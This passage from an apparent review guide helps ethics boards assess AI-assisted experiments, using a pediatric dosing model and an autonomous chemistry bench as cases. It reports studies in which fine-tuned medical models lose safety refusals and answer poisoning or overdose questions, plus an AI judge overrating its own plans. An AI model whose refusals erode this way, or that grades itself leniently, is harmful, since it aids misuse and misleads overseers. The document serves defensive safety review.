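All these forms are for research on people, so they concentrate on privacy, bias and clinical decisions. The Michigan, Washington and NC State forms have no questions about which laboratory equipment the AI can operate, whether it can alter its own safety limits, or what a malicious user could get from it. Eto's *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool*, a widely tested aid for reviewers, has the same gap. It gives IRBs prompts on misclassification, opaque reasoning, unequal performance across groups and privacy, but leaves physical harm to the board's ordinary review. According to its own page, the tool increased reviewers' confidence by 21 per cent compared with using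 no tool, but that doesn't show that they found more hazards.

Proposal B has no human participants, so its applicants would not have to fill in any of these forms. The safety office should ask them for three more things.

- Physical hazards: the most dangerous materials on the bench, and the highest temperature, pressure and quantity that the equipment can reach, even if the team expects to stay far below them.
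- Permissions: every device, account and network the AI can use, every limit it can change, and who can cut off its access.
- Misuse: who can put requests to the model, what help it could give someone who wanted to cause harm, and what would prevent this.

Without the question about permissions, the applicants could truthfully write that the bench has "software limits on temperature and pressure", and readers would not guess that the model can edit those limits.

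### Hazard analysis step by step

Applicants need a hazard analysis, which traces each possible mistake to its consequences. A board can't tell from a list of hazards alone whether anything would prevent a mistake from causing an injury. One of the most influential methods for this analysis is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers start from the losses they want to avoid, such as a death, and work back to the dangerous conditions that could cause those losses and the actions that could create those conditions. They then write a rule to prevent each action.

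*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) points out that engineers who use language models to help with STPA analyse the aircraft or the infusion pump, but not the language model. The paper applies STPA to the AI tool itself and finds hazards that the usual analysis misses, including unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed with unresolved errors.

A board doesn't need the full method. Applicants can fill in a table with five columns, one for each of these steps.

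1. List every AI output that leads to an action. A dose on a screen counts, because somebody may inject it.
2. Ask how the output could be wrong. STPA supplies four prompts: the output is missing when someone needs it, it appears when it is unsafe, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or the action it starts goes on too long or stops too soon.
3. Trace the harm. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, separate the conditions that a system commands, those that actually occur and those that its instruments observe. A model may ask for 60°C, for example, while the liquid reaches 80°C and a badly placed sensor still reports 60°C.
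4. Name the barrier that would stop the harm. It has to work when the AI is wrong, so a warning from the same model doesn't count.
5. State what remains, meaning the harm that could still occur with the barrier in place.

Three rows for Proposal A might look like this.

| AI output | How it could be wrong | Harm | Barrier | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dose for a two-year-old | Too high, because the model scales an adult dose by weight | The child's breathing slows or stops | The anaesthetist writes down her own dose before seeing the model's, and the ordering system blocks doses above a fixed maximum per kilogram | A permitted dose may still be too much for this child, so the anaesthetist stays with airway equipment ready |
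| A dose for a six-year-old | Too low | The child moves, staff give more before the first dose has taken full effect, and the total is too much | A minimum wait and a total limit for extra doses, both set without the model | A failed scan and a second appointment |
| A dose on the screen | Meant for the previous child, because the order of patients changed | A toddler receives an older child's dose | The screen shows the name and weight beside the dose, and a nurse checks them against the wristband | A wrong weight in the record would mislead both the model and the anaesthetist, so staff weigh each child that day |

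As submitted, Proposal A relies on the same barrier in every row, an anaesthetist who sees the model's dose and then decides what to give. This barrier is weak because seeing the model's dose may pull her own estimate towards it, and because her own calculation will contain the same error as the model's if the child's recorded weight is wrong. The row about a low dose also shows why applicants should trace how an error could lead to harm instead of guessing, since an error that looks safe can end in an overdose.

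Here are three rows for Proposal B.

| AI output | How it could be wrong | Harm | Barrier | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planned temperature and hydrogen pressure | Too high, because the model learned only from reactions at ordinary pressure | The reaction heats up faster than the bench can cool it, the vessel bursts and the hydrogen ignites | A relief valve, and a hardware cut-off that the model cannot edit | The valve releases hydrogen and solvent into the fume hood, and the cut-off may act too late in a very fast reaction |
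| A command to open a reactor | Sent before the pressure has fallen | Hot solvent sprays out with used catalyst, which can catch fire in air | A mechanical lock that holds until the pressure falls | The robot may drop a vial later, and nobody finds the spill until morning |
| The choice of the next reaction | The model mistakes a slow start for conditions that are too mild, and raises the heat | Unreacted material builds up and then reacts all at once | A chemist approves each increase before the robot makes it | The chemist sees the same readings and may make the same mistake |

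The applicants in Proposal B mention none of these barriers. A program that checks the format of each plan would not be enough either. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for the difference between a command the software accepts and one that is safe to carry out. All three outputs in the table could be valid commands. The spill is also a realistic worry, because *PREVENT* (2025) notes that the sensors on laboratory robots can miss small hazards such as vials and spillages, and that a dropped vial may go unnoticed.

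Some applicants will offer a mathematical guarantee instead of a table. In *Safe-SDL*, the laboratory's state *x* includes its temperatures, pressures, robot positions and stocks of material. For each hazard, engineers write a function *h(x)* that is zero or more while the state is safe from that hazard. The laboratory is safe when every function is zero or more. If the AI sends a command *u*<sub>AI</sub> that would break a limit, a controller substitutes the closest safe command, which is the safe *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*<sub>AI</sub>‖².

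The guarantee depends on knowing how the state will respond to a command. For a chemical reactor, this means knowing how fast the reaction runs and how fast heat escapes. In Proposal B, nobody has measured either for the new class of reactions on this bench, so the controller would be calculating from guesses. A board that sees "mathematically verified" should ask where the reaction data came from.

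Hazard analysis is slow work, and applicants will miss failures they can't imagine. It is more likely to succeed if the person who runs the equipment and the person who built the model fill in the table together, because each knows things the other doesn't. If a language model drafted the table, the file should identify the model and the person who checked each row.

### Why misuse needs a separate analysis

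Every row above describes an accident that begins with a mistake. Barriers against these accidents do little to prevent misuse, in which the AI correctly answers a harmful request. A pressure cut-off, for example, responds to pressure, not to the reaction's purpose, and some poisons can form at room temperature and ordinary pressure, within every limit on the bench. Someone can also send the recipe out of the building as text while the equipment is switched off.

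The mathematics of *Safe-SDL* has the same gap. Its safety functions depend on the state of the laboratory, which doesn't include instructions on someone's screen. Engineers could usefully add a rule that stops the robot from making any compound on a prohibited list, but that rule wouldn't stop the model from explaining how to make the compound elsewhere.

A misuse analysis therefore starts with people instead of outputs. The applicants list everyone who could reach the model, including colleagues with a login, outsiders who break in through the network and anyone who obtains a copy of the weights. For each, they ask what the model could provide that a library or search engine doesn't. For example, a plan tested and corrected in the lab is more useful to a poisoner than one from a textbook. The applicants then name the safeguards, such as refusals, restricted accounts or a log of requests,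 and say which would remain if someone copied the weights, since copying would bypass the accounts and the log.

In Proposal B, the team has not tested the adapted model's refusals, so it can't list them as a barrier yet. The team will produce a new version of the model every week, and the file should record what happens to the old ones. In Proposal A, misuse is a smaller concern. The model might reveal a lethal dose of sedative, but published prescribing information already includes overdose warnings, and the hospital can allow only trial staff to use the model.

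The application file can become a hazard if it contains the harmful requests a team used in testing, or the model's answers to them. Applicants should summarize this material in the application and give the details only to the one or two reviewers who need them.

### When the vendor will not disclose

Applicants sometimes leave a question blank because they can't answer it. For example, the company that built the model may treat its training data and test results as trade secrets. The MRCT Center accepts that boards will not always get complete information about proprietary systems, and advises them to consult experts on unfamiliar questions. If the company also turns down the board's request for information, the board can limit how the AI is used, require a local test or reject the application.

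Missing information about an AI matters less when its use is restricted. If the makers of the base model in Proposal B won't say what chemistry they trained it on, the safety office could allow only reactions too small and too dilute to burst the vessel, so that a bad plan from the model would just waste time.

A local test replaces the company's evidence with the applicants' own. This can be better evidence, because a company's published score may be too high if the test questions were also in the training data. Cases that the hospital recorded after the model was finished can't have been in that data. But the results of a local test apply only to the version that the team tested, so in Proposal A the hospital also needs the company's written promise to leave the model unchanged, however well the test goes.

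A board should refuse the application if the gap concerns a serious harm and neither remedy closes it. For example, if the company in Proposal A will not promise to keep the version fixed or to warn the hospital before an update, the board cannot find out by testing which model will suggest a dose next month. The applicants would then have to find another supplier or run a model on the hospital's own computers.

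Secrecy alone isn't a good reason to refuse. Doctors use drugs whose manufacturing details are confidential, because they can see how patients fared in trials. A company may also agree to show its results to one reviewer in confidence. In both proposals, the applicants did the fine-tuning themselves, so they can't blame the vendor if the file doesn't describe the data they used.

### What the consent form must say

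In Proposal A, parents decide whether a young child takes part, and researchers also seek the agreement of children old enough to give it. The University of Michigan expects consent materials to say in plain language whether the AI is experimental and whether it will influence decisions about participants. The University of Washington also wants these materials to explain whether a person reviews the outputs first, what errors could occur and what safeguards exist.

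The form should specify what nobody has tested, and on whom. "Experimental" is too weak a word for an untested tool because a parent may take it to mean "new". For Proposal A, the form could read as follows.

> A computer program will suggest a dose of sedative for your child. The program learned from studies of adults, and nobody has tested it on children. Its suggestion may be too high or too low, and we do not know how often this will happen. Too much sedative can slow or stop a child's breathing. An anaesthetist will decide the dose and stay with your child. If you say no, an anaesthetist will choose the dose without the program.

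Applicants may want to cut the admission that they don't know how often the program will be wrong. The board should insist that they keep it, because the unknown error rate is the main difference between the trial and ordinary care. The last sentence matters too, because without it some parents may think their child can't have the scan without joining the trial.

The form also has to explain accurately what happens to participants' data. The University of Wisconsin–La Crosse (2025) offers sample survey wording that warns participants that once their answers go into the AI tool "they can't be individually removed". Huang advises teams to distinguish between deleting a participant's records and retraining a model already trained on them, and not to promise retraining unless they can do it. The model in Proposal A will not train on the children's records during the trial, but it runs on a company's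 servers, so parents need to know whether the company keeps the data it receives.

The board must decide that the risk is acceptable before asking parents whether they accept it, because a signed consent form can't make up for missing evidence. Proposal B has no consent form, but the people who work in the building at night should know what is running, what could go wrong and whom to call.

### Signs of a weak file

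Huang tells applicants not to rely on labels such as "algorithm" or "machine learning". "An algorithm will assist with dosing" could describe a printed formula or a language model, and the two fail differently. A formula gives the same answer each time, so a pharmacist can check it once, whereas a language model may give two different doses for the same child.

A safety claim borrowed from another use is harder to spot because it is usually true of that use. The applicants in Proposal A could write that their model did well on cases outside its training data, without adding that every patient was an adult. The team in Proposal B could cite its reaction records, which include no reactions run under pressure. For each such claim, the board should ask which population or material it covers, and whether anyone has tested the tool under the conditions of the proposed study.

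The phrase "human in the loop" means little unless the file identifies the person and what they can do. In Proposal B, it could arguably describe the chemist who loads the reagents in the afternoon and then goes home. A useful entry names the chemist and a deputy, states that one of them reads each plan before the robot receives it, and gives them the power to reject it.

Reviewers should also be suspicious of a hazard table with "none" in every row of the last column. Few barriers are perfect, so the applicants have probably not looked hard enough. They may also fear that being open about risks will count against them, and they will be right if the board questions every risk an honest team admits but approves vaguer applications without comment.

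## Judging whether the tool has been validated for this use

Most applications for an AI-assisted experiment will describe the tool as "validated". A board can learn very little from the word alone, because applicants use it for anything from a quiz score to a clinical trial. Its technical sense can also mislead. Many developers call the cases on which they compare and adjust versions of a model during development "validation data". A team that reports a model "validated on 2,000 cases" may mean that it kept the version that did best on those cases, and that version's score on them will usually be too high. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guide for drug companies, calls such cases "tuning data" and asks companies to judge the finished model on separate test data not used in training, for instance from another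 trial or another health system.

### Reading the claim

Once a board knows which version of the model the team tested, on what cases and with which users, it should look at how the team scored the answers, because a model with a good average score can still make dangerous errors. Suppose two dosing models each match the anaesthetist's dose in 94 cases out of 100. In the other six, one model suggests slightly too little sedative and the other suggests three times the anaesthetist's dose. They are equally accurate, but no sensible hospital would use the second. The applicants should define in writing what counts as a dangerous error before the test, and report the number of these errors separately from the average score.

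The standard of comparison is harder to choose. A hospital's records show the dose an anaesthetist gave and how the child did. If the model suggests a different dose, nobody knows what that dose would have done. The original dose may have been poor, so a disagreement isn't necessarily the model's error, but a test that excuses every disagreement is worthless. The hospital could ask two anaesthetists from elsewhere to grade both doses for each child, without telling them which one came from the model. Their grades would also show how often the ordinary doses were dangerous, which the board needs to know because the children would get ordinary care without the trial.

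### Five kinds of evidence

The table puts the usual kinds of evidence in order, with the weakest first.

| Evidence | What the testers do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark | Give the model a fixed set of questions on many subjects | Whether the model knows this field |
| Field benchmark | Give it questions about one field, such as laboratory safety | Whether it can handle this institution's patients, materials or equipment |
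| Retrospective local test | Run it on the institution's own past cases | Whether it can handle live data, and how staff respond to it |
| Silent run | Run it on live cases, but record its outputs without acting on them | How staff respond to it, and whether participants do better or worse |
| Controlled trial in the same context of use | Compare outcomes with and without the tool | Rare harms, and the effect of any later change |

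Each row adds something that the row above leaves out. For example, a retrospective test uses real children's records, but someone may have corrected them since. On the morning of a scan, the weight on the chart may be a parent's guess, and a silent run would give the model that guess rather than a corrected weight.

The order holds only if the context of use is the same. For Proposal A, a large controlled trial in adults would be weaker evidence than a careful retrospective test on children, because the trial would have tested the tool on other patients. Size and care also matter, so a silent run on a dozen cases may be weaker evidence than a retrospective test on a thousand.

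Proposal A currently has results on adult cases that the team kept out of training. These results would be decent evidence for an adult trial, but for children they are about as useful as a field benchmark, showing that the model gets some things right about sedatives.

A silent run is more complicated in Proposal B because the model's choices affect later results. A chemist could plan and run each hydrogenation herself and compare her plan with the model's, but the next result would then come from her reaction, not the model's. The comparison would test the model one step at a time and would not show whether a series of individually reasonable choices leads to danger.

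### What laboratory safety benchmarks have found

Published evidence about a tool often consists of benchmark scores. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), for example, tests what models know about laboratory safety. It has 765 multiple-choice questions in line with US workplace-safety rules, and 3,128 open-ended tasks based on 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. In the open-ended tasks, a model must list the hazards in a scenario or predict the consequences of an action.

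The researchers tested eight proprietary models and eleven whose weights anyone can download. The 19 models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, and models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Vicuna families.

GPT-4o did best on the multiple-choice questions without images, scoring 86.55 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.85 per cent at predicting consequences. Identifying hazards was harder, and no model tested on it scored above 70 per cent. On average, models scored 70 per cent at naming the most common hazards but only 53 per cent at spotting ways someone might carry out the work improperly. They also did worse on chemistry scenarios than on biology or physics ones. These are bad signs for Proposal B, where the danger lies in carrying out a chemical reaction improperly.

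GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4o, had the top score for identifying hazards, 67.85 per cent. It had an advantage because it wrote longer lists, which were more likely to include the hazards on the answer sheet. When the researchers limited every model to three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini both overtook it. A board that compared only the headline scores would have chosen GPT-4o-mini over these better models.

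*LabSafety Bench* consists of questions on a screen. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to robotic lab work, with 164 tasks recorded through cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. The scenes show a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The models first answered multiple-choice questions about what they saw, then had to name the unsafe features of a scene in their own words, explain what could go wrong and write a plan of action. In the most dangerous scenes, the right plan was to refuse the task.

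Sun and colleagues tested more than thirty models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models, and others from the HunYuan, Qwen and InternVL families. The RoboBrain models, built for robots, did no better than the general-purpose ones.

The paper reports an average drop of "32.0%" from multiple choice to the open tasks, but this is 32 percentage points. The average for the 26 models in the main results falls from 70.8 to 38.8, a drop of about 45 per cent. The two scores also measure different things. The multiple-choice score is the share of correct answers, while the open-task score is an average of ten measures, some of which penalise a model for naming hazards that aren't on the expert list. Stricter marking could therefore explain part of the drop, but probably only a small part, since people with training in the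 field scored 92.0 on multiple choice and 87.3 on the open tasks under the same rules.

GPT-5.2 scored highest on the open tasks, at 53.7, but in the more dangerous scenes it underestimated the risk 33 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for the people. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 73.2 on the multiple-choice questions, but they scored 41.7 and 51.2 on the open tasks, so a board could not have used the multiple-choice results to choose between them.

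The paper also shows why a board should ask who did the marking. GPT-4o marked every model's plans, including its own. It gave its own plans 78.4 out of 100 for being workable and safe, but only 32.9 per cent of them matched the experts' plans. For human-written plans, the two figures were almost the same, at 88.4 and 85.4. If an applicant reports that "automated evaluation" found a tool safe, the board should ask for a sample that a specialist has marked by hand.

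Neither benchmark has published scores for the models that applicants are likely to propose in late 2026. The newest models that Zhou and colleagues name date from early 2025, and the newest in *LABSHIELD* date from late 2025. Developers have since released stronger models, which may score much higher. A board should therefore ask applicants to run the exact version they propose on the open-ended tasks, rather than reject a new model because GPT-4o did badly. Running these tasks takes far less time than a trial and may reveal a weakness before anyone starts the equipment.

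### From written answers to work at the bench

Even the open tasks in *LABSHIELD* end with a written plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether help from language models leads to success with real equipment. There was reason to expect that it would, because leading models had already outscored experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting.

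The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on a set of biology tasks without being taught the methods.

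Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks. Although the models had scored at expert level on written tests, beginners who used them had no visible advantage in the lab. The participants' chat records suggest this was partly because the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group came to think less of the models' help over the weeks, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

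Only nine people finished the sequence, too few to settle whether AI helped. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Other results suggest that AI may have helped. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks, which the researchers devised after seeing the results, estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

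The trial also used models from mid-2025 and people with very little laboratory experience. Its results are weak evidence about an experienced chemist using a newer model, and weaker still about a robot that follows a model's instructions directly. A board should not take the trial as reassurance about misuse, because the upper end of the range still allows for substantial help. The trial does give a board good reason not to accept a written test score in place of a test on the equipment itself.

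### Matching the evidence to the risk

A board also has to decide how strong the evidence needs to be. The draft FDA guide offers a method for this, called a risk-based credibility assessment. The company defines the question the model will help answer and the model's context of use. It then assesses the "model risk", plans and runs tests suited to that risk, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that use.

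Model risk depends on model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence behind a decision. Decision consequence is how serious the result would be if the decision were wrong. As either increases, model risk rises, and the FDA expects stricter pass marks and more detailed documentation.

In one of the FDA's two invented examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. A wrong decision could leave someone at home without treatment during a reaction, so the consequence is also high. Because both are high, the model risk is high.

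In the other example, a model examines pictures of vials to check that each contains the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch. Because the model isn't the only check, its influence is low and the model risk is medium.

The model in Proposal A has more influence than the applicants would claim, because the anaesthetist sees the model's dose before settling on her own. The applicants would probably compare their model to the vial checker, since the anaesthetist makes the final decision, but the comparison is imperfect because the manufacturer measures its sample without knowing what the model concluded. The model would have less influence if the anaesthetist wrote down her own dose first. In Proposal B, both influence and consequence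 are high, because the model chooses the reaction and nobody checks its choice before the vessel heats up.

When a person works with the model, the FDA also recommends that the company test the two together. For Proposal A, the hospital could do this without putting any child at risk. It could give anaesthetists past cases with the model's suggestions, add some dangerous doses, and count how many of those the anaesthetists accept.

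A board can borrow this reasoning, but it can't cite the guide as a rule. The guide covers AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It excludes drug discovery and leaves the protection of human participants to other rules. It also sets no performance thresholds, so a board that has classed a tool as high-risk must still decide what error rate it will accept.

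The FDA guide is also still a draft. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) invited comments until 7 April 2025, and the US health department's online index still lists the guide as draft guidance. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the pace of the agency's AI work is uncertain because its commissioner and chief AI officer have left, although the acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority. Boards don't need permission to use the two factors, so they have no reason to wait for the final version.

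### What a clean record proves

Applicants often report that a tool made no dangerous errors in testing. This result is more reassuring the more tests there were, and any board member can check the arithmetic.

Suppose the model makes a dangerous error in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through one case safely is 1 − *p*. If the cases are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a dangerous error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is large, a long clean record is very unlikely. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time, so that (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Solving for *p* gives

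*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

The bound is 9.5 per cent for 30 clean cases and 1.0 per cent for 300. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation. The last column below shows the expected number of dangerous suggestions across Proposal A's 200 children if the true rate equalled the bound.

| Clean test cases | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Dangerous suggestions among 200 children at that rate |
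|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

Thirty past cases without a dangerous dose are still compatible with a model that would suggest a dangerous dose for 19 of the 200 children. After 300 such cases the figure falls to two, but at that rate there would still be an 86 per cent chance of at least one dangerous suggestion during the trial. A children's hospital that sedates patients every week should have far more than 300 past cases, so the board can reasonably ask for them.

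These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower, even zero. They also describe the model's suggestions rather than the doses children receive. If anaesthetists caught nine out of ten dangerous suggestions, the figure of two children would fall to an average of 0.2. The board can use that calculation only if someone has measured how many bad suggestions anaesthetists catch, as in the exercise with deliberately dangerous doses. Even then, it may underestimate the risk, because an error such as a wrong weight in the record can mislead both the anaesthetist and the model.

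If one dangerous error turns up in 300 cases, the upper bound rises from 1.0 to about 1.6 per cent. If the applicants then correct the model, they need to test it on 300 new cases. A clean second run on the original cases would prove very little, because the model has been adjusted to fit them.

The formula assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones, and its result won't reveal a mismatch. If the hospital tests the model on 300 adults, the 1.0 per cent bound applies only to adults. It has tested no children, so the upper bound on the error rate for children is 100 per cent. The adult results may still give an expert some reason for optimism, but she would be relying on her knowledge of how children differ from adults rather than on the formula.

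A gap in validation is easier to overlook when the team has tested a subgroup but on too few cases. Suppose the hospital tests 300 children, but only 20 are under three. The bound is 1.0 per cent for the whole group but 13.9 per cent for the under-threes. An adult dosing model is also most likely to be wrong for the youngest children. The board should ask for enough cases in each age band in the trial, or limit the trial to the ages the team has tested.

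The cases also have to be independent. If the team describes each of 30 children in ten different ways, it has 300 answers but only 30 independent cases, and the proper bound on the error rate may be closer to 9.5 per cent than to 1.0. Leaving out awkward cases can also make the error rate look too low. Researchers often drop records with missing weights or unusual diagnoses because they are hard to score, and those may be the children the model gets wrong.

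A clean record would be hard to build up under Proposal B. If the bench ran 40 reactions in a week without a dangerous plan, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of dangerous plans would be 7.2 per cent. The team would then retrain the model, and the count for the new version would restart from zero. The bound also holds only if the reactions are independent, and they aren't, because the model bases each one on the last.

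### If every tool needs validation first

Researchers may reply that these demands are circular. Only a controlled trial in children can fully validate the model in Proposal A, and the board won't allow the trial until someone has validated the model. If every board reasoned like this, no tool could enter a new field and no new medicine could reach children.

The reply works against a board that won't approve a controlled trial until one has already been done. But the hospital can gather weaker evidence first, by testing the model on past paediatric cases and then in a silent run, without any child's dose depending on the output. Similarly, new drugs reach their first patients after laboratory and animal studies, which can't prove that a drug is safe in people but do screen out many that aren't. Proposal A skips the equivalent steps, which the hospital could complete if the board sent the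 proposal back.

The FDA's draft also avoids an all-or-nothing answer. If the evidence is too weak for the model risk, it lists five possible responses.

- Add other evidence to the decision, so that less depends on the model.
- Test the model more rigorously, or develop it further with more data.
- Introduce controls that reduce the risk.
- Change the modelling approach.
- Reject the proposed context of use, or revise it.

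Most of these let a project continue in some form. For instance, the hospital could begin with the older children, for whom adult data are a better guide.

The FDA takes a similar approach to laboratory and computer methods that can replace animal tests. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), under draft guidance from March 2026 the agency can consider a method that has not been formally validated, as one part of the evidence, if it suits the question. The agency also warns that accepting a method in one review does not approve it for others. An ethics board could treat an unvalidated AI the same way, giving its output some weight in a decision that also rests on better-understood evidence.

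Some projects can't get enough of even the weaker evidence. A hospital might want to use a model for a disease with 40 known patients in the country. If the model got all 40 right, the upper bound on its error rate would still be 7.2 per cent, and there would be no more patients to test it on. The objection is strong here, because a board that insists on 300 cases will never approve such a project, and the patients may have no decent alternative. To approve the project, the board would have to rely on limiting the harm that an error could do and on telling participants frankly how little anyone knows.

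Proposal B is in between. Nobody has run these hydrogenations on this bench, so there are no local records to test the model against. The team could ask the model to plan reactions from the published literature and compare its plans with what chemists did, but the general model may have been trained on those papers. It would be better for a chemist to plan and supervise a first set of small reactions on the bench while the team records the model's own plans for comparison. That would delay the unattended work by some weeks, but it would also give the team its first measurements of how much heat these reactions release, which it should want before leaving a human or an AI to run them overnight.

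## Models adapted to a field without safety work in that field

A model that has been fine-tuned for a field, but has had no safety work in that field, warrants extra caution until someone has tested it. Neither the safety record of its parent, the model it was adapted from, nor a description of the training data reliably predicts how it will behave. In one comparison, a medical version of a Llama model gave unsafe answers to 61 per cent of dangerous questions, while its parent did so for under 2 per cent. Another medical version of the same parent did so for under 5 per cent. Both teams could truthfully have given a board the same description, that they had fine-tuned a safety-trained model for medicine.

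Extra caution here means that the board asks for a test before it relies on an adapted model, without presuming that every such model is unfit.

### Refusals, accuracy and admitting ignorance

Fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses requests, how accurately it describes hazards and how readily it flags gaps in its knowledge. One of these can increase while another decreases, and they matter for different kinds of harm.

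Refusals mainly protect against misuse. If the model in Proposal B no longer refuses requests for dangerous compounds, anyone with a login can ask it for one. Refusals also prevent some accidents, because a well-meaning user may ask for something dangerous by mistake, such as opening a reactor that is still under pressure.

Accuracy about hazards matters most for preventing accidents. A model that has learned a field's chemistry may plan safer reactions than the model it was adapted from, even if it refuses harmful requests less reliably.

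A model that gives an answer when it should express uncertainty can also cause accidents, especially in an untested field. Suppose an anaesthetist in Proposal A asks about a dose for a two-year-old. A general model may warn that doses for small children need a specialist. The adapted model was trained on thousands of adult cases that ended in a dose, and perhaps none that ended in "I don't know", so it may give a number without that warning.

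Researchers have tested refusals much more than the other two properties, partly because refusals are easy to count.

### Why harmless training data can weaken refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse after it has learned most of its language and facts. Fine-tuning on field data then adjusts the same weights, and those data rarely include refusals. The 30,000 records in Proposal B describe reactions that somebody ran, so nothing in that training rewards the model for continuing to decline harmful requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) suggests that training a model to answer clinical questions makes it more compliant in general and, as a side effect, less likely to refuse.

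*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) summarises earlier research on why adapting a model to a field so easily weakens its safe behaviour. Safety training is often shallow, mostly affecting the first few words of an answer. The features of the weights that produce safe behaviour also overlap with those that produce general ability, so it is hard to change one without disturbing the other.

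Retraining a model could make it less safe because of the new content or just because of the process itself. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran an experiment that separates these two causes. They fine-tuned two small models on two general collections of questions and answers, neither of which contained any safety-related questions. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests. In every combination of model and collection, the fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of the requests than the original.

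The team then trained one of the models on the same questions, but with its own answers in place of the human ones. This did far less damage, and with one collection the model became slightly safer at first. The new content therefore seems to cause most of the loss of safety, even when it is harmless.

If so, a model may lose more when the field's data are unlike what it would normally write. Terse reaction records fit that description, which is a reason to worry about Proposal B. But Fraser and colleagues didn't test laboratory records, so this remains a guess until the team tests its own model.

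### Comparisons between adapted models and their parents

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, put 1,100 high-risk medical questions to 15 models. The questions include covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and harm to a fetus, and about 40 per cent of them imitate a professional or forensic enquiry. A language model then judged whether each answer contained anything unsafe and, more strictly, whether it gave instructions concrete enough to follow.

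Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general model with safety training, gave unsafe answers to 1.6 per cent of the questions. UltraMedical, a medical model built from it, gave unsafe answers to 61.2 per cent. Most of these were usable, since 47.5 per cent of UltraMedical's answers contained concrete instructions, compared with 1.5 per cent of Llama's. However, another medical model built from the same Llama model gave unsafe answers to only 4.8 per cent of the questions.

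UltraMedical did worst on questions about anaesthetising people for illegal organ removal. It gave unsafe answers to 92.7 per cent of them, compared with 11.8 per cent for its parent model. Li and colleagues say this category is difficult because the harmful requests resemble ordinary teaching about anaesthesia. The result is relevant to the board in Proposal A because the model there routinely deals with sedation.

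*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tests whether models still respond safely when a user works up to a harmful request over three turns of conversation. It contains 2,345 conversations in Japanese, built around the ethical guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. Two language models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Qwen3-8B, a general model, averaged 5.60, and the medical model built from it averaged 4.50. The larger Qwen3-32B averaged 6.40, and its medical version averaged 4.85. Starting from a larger model did not prevent the drop, although the larger medical model still scored slightly higher than the smaller one.

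Paramkusham found milder effects in three very small models adapted for healthcare, law and finance. Before adaptation, two of the three refused nearly all of 200 harmful requests. After adaptation, the share they failed to refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise was in Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training, from 1.5 to 11.8 per cent.

In the same study, factual accuracy and refusals didn't always change in the same direction. On a test of common misconceptions, Gemma-2 2B lost between 5.6 and 6.9 points after healthcare and finance training. Llama 3.2 1B gained about 2 points after law and finance training, while its refusals mostly weakened slightly. The test covers general knowledge, so these results aren't direct evidence about laboratory hazards.

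| Parent and adapted model | Measure | Parent | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and UltraMedical | Unsafe answers | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and another medical version | Unsafe answers | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B and II-Medical-8B | Safety score out of 10 | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| Qwen3-32B and II-Medical-32B-Preview | Safety score out of 10 | 6.40 | 4.85 |
| Gemma-2 2B before and after healthcare training | Harmful requests not refused | 1.5% | 11.8% |
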